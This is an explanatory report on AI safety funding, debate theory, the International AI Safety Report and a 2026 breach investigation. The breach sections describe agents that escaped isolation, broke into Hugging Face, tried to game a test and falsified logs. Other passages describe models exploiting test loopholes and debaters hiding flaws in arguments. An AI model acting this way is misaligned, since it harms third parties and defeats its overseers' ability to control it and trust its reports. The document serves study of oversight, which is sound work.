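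A third grant went to LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded. It is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, both in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Bengio also sits on the fund's advisory board, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In a field this small, good advisers often have ties to applicants, so it is important that they stay out of decisions about their own organisations.

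### The second round that did not open

In February 2026 the government said a second round would open that summer. By August the fund's website said, without giving a reason, that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute still expected to offer other academic grants.

Staff departures may be part of the explanation. In June several members of the alignment team, which had run the fund, joined Geoffrey Irving in founding Resolution. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he had left the institute because it was better for his partner to return to the United States.

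Coefficient Giving granted Resolution $160 million, of which $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs. The whole grant is more than four times the Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million). It was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, while the Alignment Project's winners waited more than five months after the application deadline. However, the Alignment Project had to consider hundreds of applicants it didn't know, while Coefficient was backing one well-known team.

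A single funding round can start 60 projects, but it is a weak basis for a career. For example, a mathematician who moves into alignment on a two-year grant needs some reason to expect another grant after it.

### Debate: how a weak judge could check a strong AI

Debate is an example of this kind of theory. The fund's agenda contains many questions about it, though the UK AI Security Institute says this reflects what its own teams had studied, not a view that debate matters most.

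Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, asked how much a weak judge could learn from two strong AI systems that argue against each other. Their judge H is any algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, H can answer only fairly easy questions. If one AI system gives it a proof to check, it can also answer questions that have short proofs. If two systems, Alice and Bob, take turns, the answer to a question q is "yes" exactly when

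∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

In words, Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has an answer (x₂), and so on until the judge says yes. Irving and colleagues showed that perfect play in such debates can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is who would win a turn-limited game of Go if both sides played perfectly.

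They illustrate the result with counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice says that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are really six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must then say how many are in each half of the range. Because her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must also be wrong, and Bob chooses a half with a wrong count for the next round.

| Range in dispute | Primes, according to Alice | Actual primes |
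|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to check Alice's additions and notice that 15 is 3 × 5. With about a million numbers, the debate would need 20 halvings instead of four, and the judge would still test only one number.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little of a debate the judge needs to read. Suppose the question requires a computation with s elementary steps, each combining two bits. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes log₂ s bits, and then three more bits for Alice's result at that step and its two inputs. For a computation of about a million steps, the judge reads 23 bits.

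Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime example, Bob can choose the false half only if he can count the primes himself. Real AI systems have limited computing power, and a dishonest debater can exploit that limit.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described having people debate physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. They found several dishonest tactics and changed the rules to stop them. For example, they let a debater question a "copy" of the opponent who did not know how the debate had continued, so that the opponent could no longer shift the meaning of a vague statement.

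They could not stop a dishonest debater from building a long argument with a fatal mistake that neither side could locate. The honest debater could only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest one could reply that anyone who knew of a mistake should be able to point to it.

Barnes and Christiano give a simplified example with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, and therefore has none. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to know which to attack.

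A judge could learn to distrust this argument because factoring is known to be hard. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss, since honest ones were also long and depended on many steps. If one step in a thousand is false, a judge who checks a step at random will find it correct 99.9% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate might be reliable only for arguments that are short or that remain correct despite a few mistakes. They feared that many important decisions could not be justified with either kind of argument.

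### What newer protocols prove

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) sets out rules under which an honest debater with limited computing power can beat a dishonest one with far more. But the debater making the argument has to write all of it out in steps that a person could judge, and for a complex task the argument may be impossibly long.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead lets Alice divide her claim into smaller ones and has Bob estimate the probability that each is true. Alice must then name an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. If she has written a large program with a bug that neither of them can find, Bob can give low probabilities to her claims that the parts work. She cannot show which estimate is wrong, so Bob wins without finding the bug. An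 honest Alice can win by supplying enough tests to show that the program probably works, even if a few of the tests are unreliable.

The first version of this paper had a mistake in its main theorem, caused by how it defined a "stable" argument. An argument is stable if its conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake, corrected it and became co-authors. They then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026).

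In their example, a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so she must be lying about at least 17 of the 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random, which gives him at least a 17 in 66 chance, about 26%, of choosing a lie. After 11 independent attempts, he has more than a 95% chance of having caught her at least once.

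If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single lie could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. He can object that her argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses at once. The protocol measures sensitivity by a number ρ, called fractional block sensitivity. Give each of Alice's answers i a weight tᵢ of at least zero. Then

ρ = the smallest possible Σ tᵢ such that Σ_{i∈B} tᵢ ≥ 1 for every set B of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion.

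With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ = 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 papers, ρ is 50. Bob picks answer i with probability tᵢ/ρ, which gives him at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a lie.

Checking whether each paper is correct may need another round of debate. If Alice must keep ρ at or below a limit r in each of d rounds, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/rᵈ. With a limit of 4, five rounds, and 99 smaller claims at each division, Bob would need about 3,070 repeated debates to catch a false claim with 95% probability, while a judge checking every final claim would have to check about 9.5 billion.

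The earlier protocol guaranteed only that Bob could win on average, using a strategy that might depend on Alice's. In the new protocol, one simple strategy works against any Alice and on every question. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking people questions. Researchers who want a much stronger guarantee must therefore change that assumption.

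This rejects tangled arguments, including some that are true. In a proof with 100 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 100, so Alice would lose unless she found a more robust argument for the same conclusion. The theorem also assumes that people judge the final small claims correctly, which is hardest to guarantee on the vague questions where debate would be most useful.

Practice lags behind the theory. Irving told 80,000 Hours that today's models can keep up this kind of adversarial reasoning for only a couple of turns before their accuracy falls. More encouragingly, Li and colleagues cite experiments in which debate helped weaker language models judge stronger ones, and a DeepSeek mathematics model trained with one model criticising proofs and another criticising the criticism.

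### Other ways to organise basic research

The October result came from the kind of specialists the Alignment Project wants to attract, but the project did not fund it. A Coefficient grant to Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, supported Li, and the US National Science Foundation supported Xun. Coefficient, under its earlier name Open Philanthropy, had also made a grant to that university for research on AI safety and complexity theory. Funding an established professor who can find and supervise younger theorists is a simple alternative to an open competition.

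The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder that also backs the Alignment Project, has a more focused programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams in formal verification and in category theory, the abstract study of how mathematical structures fit together. A proof that a system meets its requirements could offer more assurance than any number of tests. But the system could still fail at its purpose if the requirements were wrong, like Russell and Norvig's robot vacuum cleaner, which can meet its stated requirement and leave the floor dirty.

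Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center is a small non-profit with its own agenda. In 2022 Open Philanthropy gave it $1.25 million over two years to look for methods that developers could use on existing systems and that would still work on future ones, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*. Iliad and Principles of Intelligence (formerly PIBBSS) focus more on people, using events and fellowships to bring mathematicians and scientists into alignment research.

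Resolution wants to combine several of these approaches in one organisation with 40 to 80 full-time-equivalent staff within two years. Its founders argue that separate groups exchange ideas too slowly. For instance, debate theory may show that honest play is the best strategy, but learning theory is needed to show whether training would lead a model to adopt it. But a single organisation can spread its leaders' mistakes as quickly as their insights. Resolution hopes to prevent this by giving each research director control over hiring and direction.

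### Is theory too slow?

Research on debate took eight years to get from the first paper to the October protocol, and debate is still not a tested way to align a powerful model. Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years. If he is right, most research that moves at that pace will come too late.

Theorists concede much of this. Resolution's founders write that no non-profit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies build their largest models. They say existing theory moves at "academic speed" while developers learn much faster from their products and experiments. Irving says companies neglect theory because they have learned to trust experiments after decades of success.

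Irving defends theory by arguing that experiments on today's models may not reveal how models that are much stronger will behave. He recalls Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022 that had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Newer models may carry good behaviour over to new tasks more reliably, but he thinks it would be unwise to depend on this. A mathematical model can describe a system that nobody has built yet, although its assumptions may be wrong.

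The newer defence is that AI can speed up theory. Resolution points to an OpenAI model's 2026 disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim from 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. AI systems have solved many other open problems since. Irving argues that theory may be easier to automate than experimental research because a proof is either right or wrong, which gives an AI system a clear goal and people a way to check its work. This partly answers MIRI's old worry that nobody could trust a possibly deceptive system to help with alignment, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on the intentions of the system that wrote it.

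That advantage begins only once somebody has stated the right problem. Resolution's founders suspect that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and they say current models lack the judgement of the best researchers. The mistake in prover-estimator debate came from a definition. A proof checker can establish that a theorem follows from a definition of "stable", but not that the definition describes arguments people should trust. Automation therefore makes well-posed questions, and the people who can write them, more valuable. The founders say they are not confident that automation will work in time.

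Even so, the case for funding theory is strong, because theoretical research costs little compared with AI development and some results are useful before the whole problem is solved. A proof that a method must fail, for example, can stop a company from relying on it. But projects that need ten years of undisturbed work are a poor investment for anyone who shares Irving's forecast, unless AI shortens them greatly.

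Automation also changes whom the field trains. Irving describes Resolution as a move from field-building towards machines. It will hire experienced researchers and does not plan to take on people who need much mentoring. Its founders acknowledge that this may reduce opportunities for younger theorists, who often bring new ideas, and may draw senior people away from other groups. Those younger theorists will have to look to universities, smaller programmes and a public fund, though the fund is closed to applications.

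## The International AI Safety Report: scientists advising governments

Few governments can test the most capable AI models themselves, as the UK AI Security Institute does. The International AI Safety Report gives all governments a shared summary of the research. The countries at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 agreed to support it, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal deep-learning pioneer, to lead it. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task.

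### Who writes it and who can change it

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the founding rules, which let governments advise on the report but not veto it. Each country that attended Bletchley nominates one member of an Expert Advisory Panel. Bengio, as chair, appoints the writers and decides the scope and the final wording. When panel members disagree, he looks for a compromise first, then decides himself. Members who still object to the near-final text can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The writers must say where experts agree, and where and why they disagree, and may not recommend policies.

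Not all the nominees are scientists. The July 2025 list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* includes Canada's chief science adviser, a Sony executive for Japan and a Commerce Department lawyer for the United States. So the panel is partly a way for governments to advise the scientists. Its members are also supposed to promote the findings in their own countries. In *'The stakes are high'* (2025), Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, told Silicon Republic that he had acted as a link to his country's AI experts.

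More than 30 people wrote the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Specialists commented on early drafts of its chapters. The panel then read a combined draft, as did senior researchers, civil society organisations, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), the writing team used comments where it thought appropriate and had full discretion over the content. Governments can argue against a passage or withhold their support, but they cannot delete text.

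Several writers work for organisations in the AI safety community, including Apollo Research, Epoch AI, Forethought and GovAI. Others come from outside it, such as Sayash Kapoor of Princeton. He and his colleague Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser to the report, are known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. The secretariat is split between the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, which Bengio founded. The UK government (2025) says Britain will provide its part of the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home.

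### How the climate panel differs

The British government said the rules for the report drew on the practice of bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the United Nations. Both the report and the IPCC's assessments summarise existing research and go through outside review as drafts. But governments have much more control over the IPCC. They help to choose its experts and set the scope of its work, as *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) explains. They also approve its Summary for Policymakers line by line.

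Line-by-line approval is slow and can weaken the text, but governments that have approved every line can't easily disown the result. Bengio can publish a conclusion that a government dislikes, but that government can ignore it.

Oxford Martin AIGI's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a middle course for a separate United Nations panel. An advisory council could change the wording of a report if two-thirds of its members agreed to each amendment, and the report would include notes of dissent. No single country could block a finding under that rule, but a large enough group of countries could, even if the evidence supported the finding.

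The IPCC has produced six main assessments in 37 years, a pace too slow for AI. Bengio's team publishes a report every year, and it issued updates in October and November 2025 because the annual edition was already becoming outdated. Bengio's *Second Key Update* (2025), published in November, covered technical safeguards and how developers manage risk.

### What the two editions found

An interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), came out in May 2024 with contributions from 75 experts. By its own account, it offered no confident view in many cases because scientists had not yet reached a consensus.

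The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) appeared in January 2025. Almost 100 experts contributed, and 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated the report's panel. It grouped the dangers into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as disruption to employment. The experts differed most over loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Some thought this implausible in the next several years, and others thought it likely.

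More than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition, and 29 countries and the same three international bodies nominated panel members. It focused on risks from the most capable systems and left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition had covered. Bengio said this would avoid repeating other work, including the UN panel's. The narrower scope also extended the division between AI safety and AI ethics to international advice.

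Evidence for several dangers had grown. In 2025, several companies had released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out, after testing, that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Criminals and groups associated with states were using AI in cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Models had also become more likely to recognise a test and to exploit loopholes in it, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues nevertheless judged that AI systems were not yet capable enough to cause a loss of control. They found no overall effect on employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing.

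The finding on programming is the easiest to follow between the editions. In early 2025, AI agents could reliably complete some tasks that would take a human programmer up to ten minutes. A year later the figure was about half an hour. The chair's office mentioned tasks of "multiple hours" in its press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Both figures can be right, since an agent may complete a longer task on some attempts but not reliably.

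Experts expected agents to handle well-defined tasks of several days by 2030 if progress continued at the same rate. The 2026 edition used only evidence published before December 2025. Its description of programming was badly out of date within a year because newer models often manage day-long tasks.

If the report followed a five-year cycle like the IPCC's, and the length of task that AI agents can do tripled every year, that length would grow by a factor of 3⁵ = 243 between reports. Officials would still be reading about ten-minute tasks when agents could do 40 hours of work.

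### Summits with other aims

The early summits gave the report an audience, and Bengio's team presented the interim version in Seoul in May 2024. Governments and companies agreed at Bletchley and Seoul to address the risks of AI but avoided binding rules, according to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

The first full edition was ready for the Paris summit in February 2025, but President Emmanuel Macron, the host, gave priority to promoting French AI companies. Stuart Russell complained that the summit had turned from risk to "commercial opportunities". A commentary in The Straits Times blamed American pressure for moving most discussion of safety into side rooms. JD Vance, the US vice president, told the summit that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025). The United States refused to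 sign the final declaration, which called for AI to be open, ethical and safe. Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It* wrongly calls the declaration a treaty.

India called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. In a foreword to the report's second edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, connected safety with fair access to computing power and data. Developing countries have good reason to connect the two, because missing out on AI's benefits may seem to them the more immediate danger. The same edition estimates that fewer than 10% of people use AI in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

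*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the summits have come to involve more countries. But each aim added to the summits leaves less time for the risks that the report was commissioned to study. Bengio had not expected the Indian summit to produce a treaty. In *Yoshua Bengio*, a Transformer interview published as the second edition came out, he said that international coordination "can be informal" and that such events help it.

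The United States did not support the second edition. Bengio said that American officials had commented on drafts but declined to sign the final version. It is unclear whether they objected to its content or were simply withdrawing from international agreements. Their refusal hurt the report more politically than scientifically. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard and MIT still helped to write it, and the main American AI companies reviewed it. But most of those companies' leading models fall under American law, and the American government now has no nominee whose job is to promote the findings in Washington.

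Other governments have made some use of the report. Australia published a summary on an official website, *International AI safety report 2026*, naming its nominee and the Australian organisations that had contributed. The report has also given officials a term, the "evidence dilemma", for the problem that rules written too early may not work, while waiting for proof may leave people unprotected. The UN panel made nearly the same point in its preliminary report in July 2026, but Bengio co-chairs that panel, so the repetition is weak evidence that the idea has spread. Laws or budgets that a government attributes to the report are harder to find.

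### Chinese and Western scientists

Scientists from rival countries can sometimes agree on more than their governments do. In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, Bengio and Russell met Chinese and other Western researchers at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They convened the meeting with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI published the result in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

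The 19 signatories wrote that AI may threaten humanity's existence in the coming decades. Because they spoke for themselves, they could demand what the International AI Safety Report may not even recommend:

- Developers should have to register models above a certain level of capability and let outsiders audit them.
- Governments should monitor large data centres and define "red lines". If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down every copy at once.
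- The leading companies should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

The Singapore conference of April 2025 was larger and aimed for less. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part. Besides academics, they included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and from the British, Japanese, Korean and Singaporean AI institutes. A planning committee wrote a draft, and participants commented on it over several rounds. The result was a list of technical research priorities, which Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) published as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They divided the research according to when it is needed:

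- **Assessment** measures how likely and how severe a harm is, for instance by testing for dangerous abilities or finding ways for outsiders to audit a model without being able to steal it.
- **Development** covers specifying what a system should do, building it and checking that it meets the specification.
- **Control** begins once the system is in use. It includes monitoring the system, intervening when something goes wrong and preparing society for failures.

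The borders between these areas depend on what counts as the system. For example, a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons belongs to development if it is part of the system, and to control if it is a separate safeguard.

Song and colleagues also looked for subjects where rivals would benefit from sharing information. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but exchange safety information, because an accident harms the whole industry. AI developers might likewise share methods for evaluating risk, or agree on the level of capability at which a model needs stronger protection. This is a promising basis for work between China and the United States, provided the shared research does little to make anyone's models more capable.

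These agreements are less independent than they seem. Five of the eight members of the Singapore planning committee had signed the Ditchley statement, including Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report. The Singapore list also drew heavily on that report, so a minister who sees the same conclusion in all three documents is partly hearing from the same people.

### From agreement to decisions

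Supporters of this kind of advice can point to a large change in what governments discuss. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). By November, 32 countries and the European Commission had signed a call by Norway and Finland for control of the most capable models. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing severe risks in 2025, and a few jurisdictions have begun to require such practices by law. Those laws are the supporters' best evidence, because they require companies to do things experts had recommended for years.

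But the experts' advice coincided with the spread of ChatGPT, real cyberattacks and warnings from the companies themselves, any of which could have alarmed politicians without a report. The demands made at Ditchley are far from being met. Most measures to manage risk were still voluntary when the 2026 edition came out. The leading companies also seem to spend far less than a third of their research budgets on safety, if Glass.ai's count of their safety staff is even a rough guide.

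On balance, expert agreement has done more to put AI risk on the agenda than to determine what governments do about it. A finding about a particular model can prompt action much faster, as it did when British ministers responded to the Mythos test. The International AI Safety Report describes how the risks are developing in general, which helps officials understand such a test but seldom gives them a reason to act immediately.

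### What the UN now wants from experts

At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, in November 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risk within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). His envoy, Amandeep Gill, who was the UN's nominee to Bengio's advisory panel, said countries would use the framework to build their own safety institutions, and that it would be neither a treaty nor regulation.

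Many countries would be starting from almost nothing. Gill said low-income countries have six teams that respond to computer security incidents, compared with 500 in high-income countries. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists what Guterres wants countries to share, including approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models.

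The UN already has a scientific body that could help, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in August 2025. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members to three-year terms, including two from the United States and two from China. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel peace laureate. The panel must report every year. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, governments could not agree on detailed working rules for it and passed a vague resolution instead. Detailed rules will matter more if governments are to act on the panel's findings.

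Guterres is asking experts not only to summarise research but also to make assessments comparable, so that a test in Kenya and a test in Japan measure the same thing. This will take patience, since researchers in Singapore used such different definitions that Song and colleagues had to write a glossary for their own document. He is also asking experts to learn from incidents and near misses. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested copying NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, which exists because companies hesitated to give safety data directly to their regulator. Experts could then revise an assessment between annual editions in response to incident reports.

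Testing also has to happen in more places. The day before the summit, the UN panel published a paper noting that models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. Local researchers are best placed to find those failures.

Independent evaluation of the newest models is the hardest part, because evaluators need access to them. Even the UK AI Security Institute depends on the goodwill of the companies and the US government. Two leaders at the summit suggested how other countries might gain some leverage. Macron, speaking by video, proposed giving companies access to markets only if they accept safety principles. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted every buyer to have the right to cut off a model in an emergency. Barbados could hardly impose such a condition alone, but a large group of countries might. Guterres leaves office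 at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade them.

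## The 2026 Hugging Face breach: outside researchers called in

The independent evaluation that Guterres wants requires people who can investigate an AI system and companies that will give them access. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Agents are AI systems that can work on a task for a long time without supervision. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study the risks of advanced AI, to examine what its agents had done.

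### How the breach came to light

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computers, and had reduced the models' safeguards to see their full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to communicate and reach the internet, then entered parts of Hugging Face's systems. They obtained private code and some internal data, though nobody had told them to do any of this.

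The agents were trying to cheat on their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the right answer through an earlier shortcut, but they acted as if the scoring software would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

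Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own network until 19 July. It connected that activity to Hugging Face the next day, informed the company, and made the matter public on 21 July.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. It acknowledges in its technical report that one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the same kind of test, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI repaired the affected software and resumed testing three days later, although the managers in charge of the response still did not understand how much the agents were communicating.

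### Six days on site

METR reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, eight days after the public disclosure. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigation that followed. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood were to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

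OpenAI gave the outside researchers about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning. They also received a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the internal model that had led the attack, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask OpenAI for any further data.

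The return visits gave the investigators much better evidence. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196, found with a simple search for every agent that had used the message board. The investigators then traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. On the same visit they learned that a label they had taken for a phase of a project was the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the work.

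The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, then took part anyway. Agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, though every case they found was small and easy to spot.

There was too much material for a team of three to read, so Wijk and colleagues gave much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a smaller part in the attack. Those agents wrote more than a thousand pages and made mistakes that the team sometimes took a long time to notice. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk called the agents' analysis "very credulous" because the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it.

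Even this imperfect help depended on OpenAI, which gave the investigators about $400,000 of free model use and raised their speed limit tenfold. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Greenblatt later wrote that he lacked "good approaches for understanding/overseeing the activity and aims of AI" when many agents work together. The investigators were available quickly, but they lacked adequate methods for an incident of this size.

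### The limits of the investigation

The investigators published their 91-page report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own. They had agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and whether the design of the test had contributed. OpenAI had requested the last question.

The agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. The outside researchers could explain what the agents did in July, but the public had to rely on OpenAI to explain why it had missed the warnings in May and June.

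Wijk and colleagues were free to describe the scope and general terms of their work. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It also limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while their private report contained more than 100. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

They also admit that, while drafting and editing, they were aware their report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions. They stand by their conclusions.

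People whom OpenAI had not invited made some of the later discoveries. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts in May and used them to probe the site. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May event, but researchers told Reuters that the activity seemed to go beyond what OpenAI had described, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. The researchers found no evidence that the probing led to a breach at that time. In other cases, OpenAI acknowledged its agents' involvement only after outsiders had reported it publicly.

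Unlike Wiedermann-Moeller, the invited team had access to the agents' reasoning, but it had much less freedom than he did, since he could choose his own dates and questions.

### Why investigators were available

Redwood was founded in 2021 and has been funded mainly by philanthropy, including a $36 million grant it received eight months before the breach. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, only free use of its models. Donors had supported both organisations before the breach, whereas a firm that OpenAI hired afterwards would have depended on OpenAI for its fee.

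METR also had relevant experience. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), AI companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' reasoning, and decided which non-public information METR could publish. On 28 July, a day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR published a plan for investigating such incidents. Six of the seven questions it later answered closely resembled questions in that plan. By then METR had recorded 44 cases in which agents had acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

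METR and Redwood also each had a researcher at OpenAI for another project. From 21 July to 11 August, the two researchers tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

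The breach is weaker evidence for the field's courses and fellowships. Wijk and Greenblatt are the chief scientists of their organisations, so the investigation relied on some of the field's most senior people. Redwood's mentoring at MATS may help train future investigators, but the work in July required people who already knew how to study misbehaving models and could negotiate with a company in a crisis.

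### What OpenAI and officials did next

OpenAI delayed its most advanced reinforcement learning runs. It promised to isolate its test environments better, restrict internet access and use more computing power to monitor models' reasoning. It also plans to apply stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's development and to handle incidents through one central process. This last change addresses a fault, since one team had seen the agents' messages weeks before the managers handling the outage understood them. The investigators' remit did not include judging these plans.

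Democratic congressman Suhas Subramanyam said companies should have to report such incidents and containment failures. He co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act and has asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan proposal for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. In November, California sued OpenAI. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

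Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. About three weeks later OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the breach. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). Another, Tomek Korbak, said he had heard he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job (Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)).

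OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising safety concerns and says all three broke its rules on sensitive information. It has not published the details, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Either way, the firings may make other employees more cautious with investigators, who learned much of what they know about the breach from OpenAI's staff.

### Who may look, and who may publish

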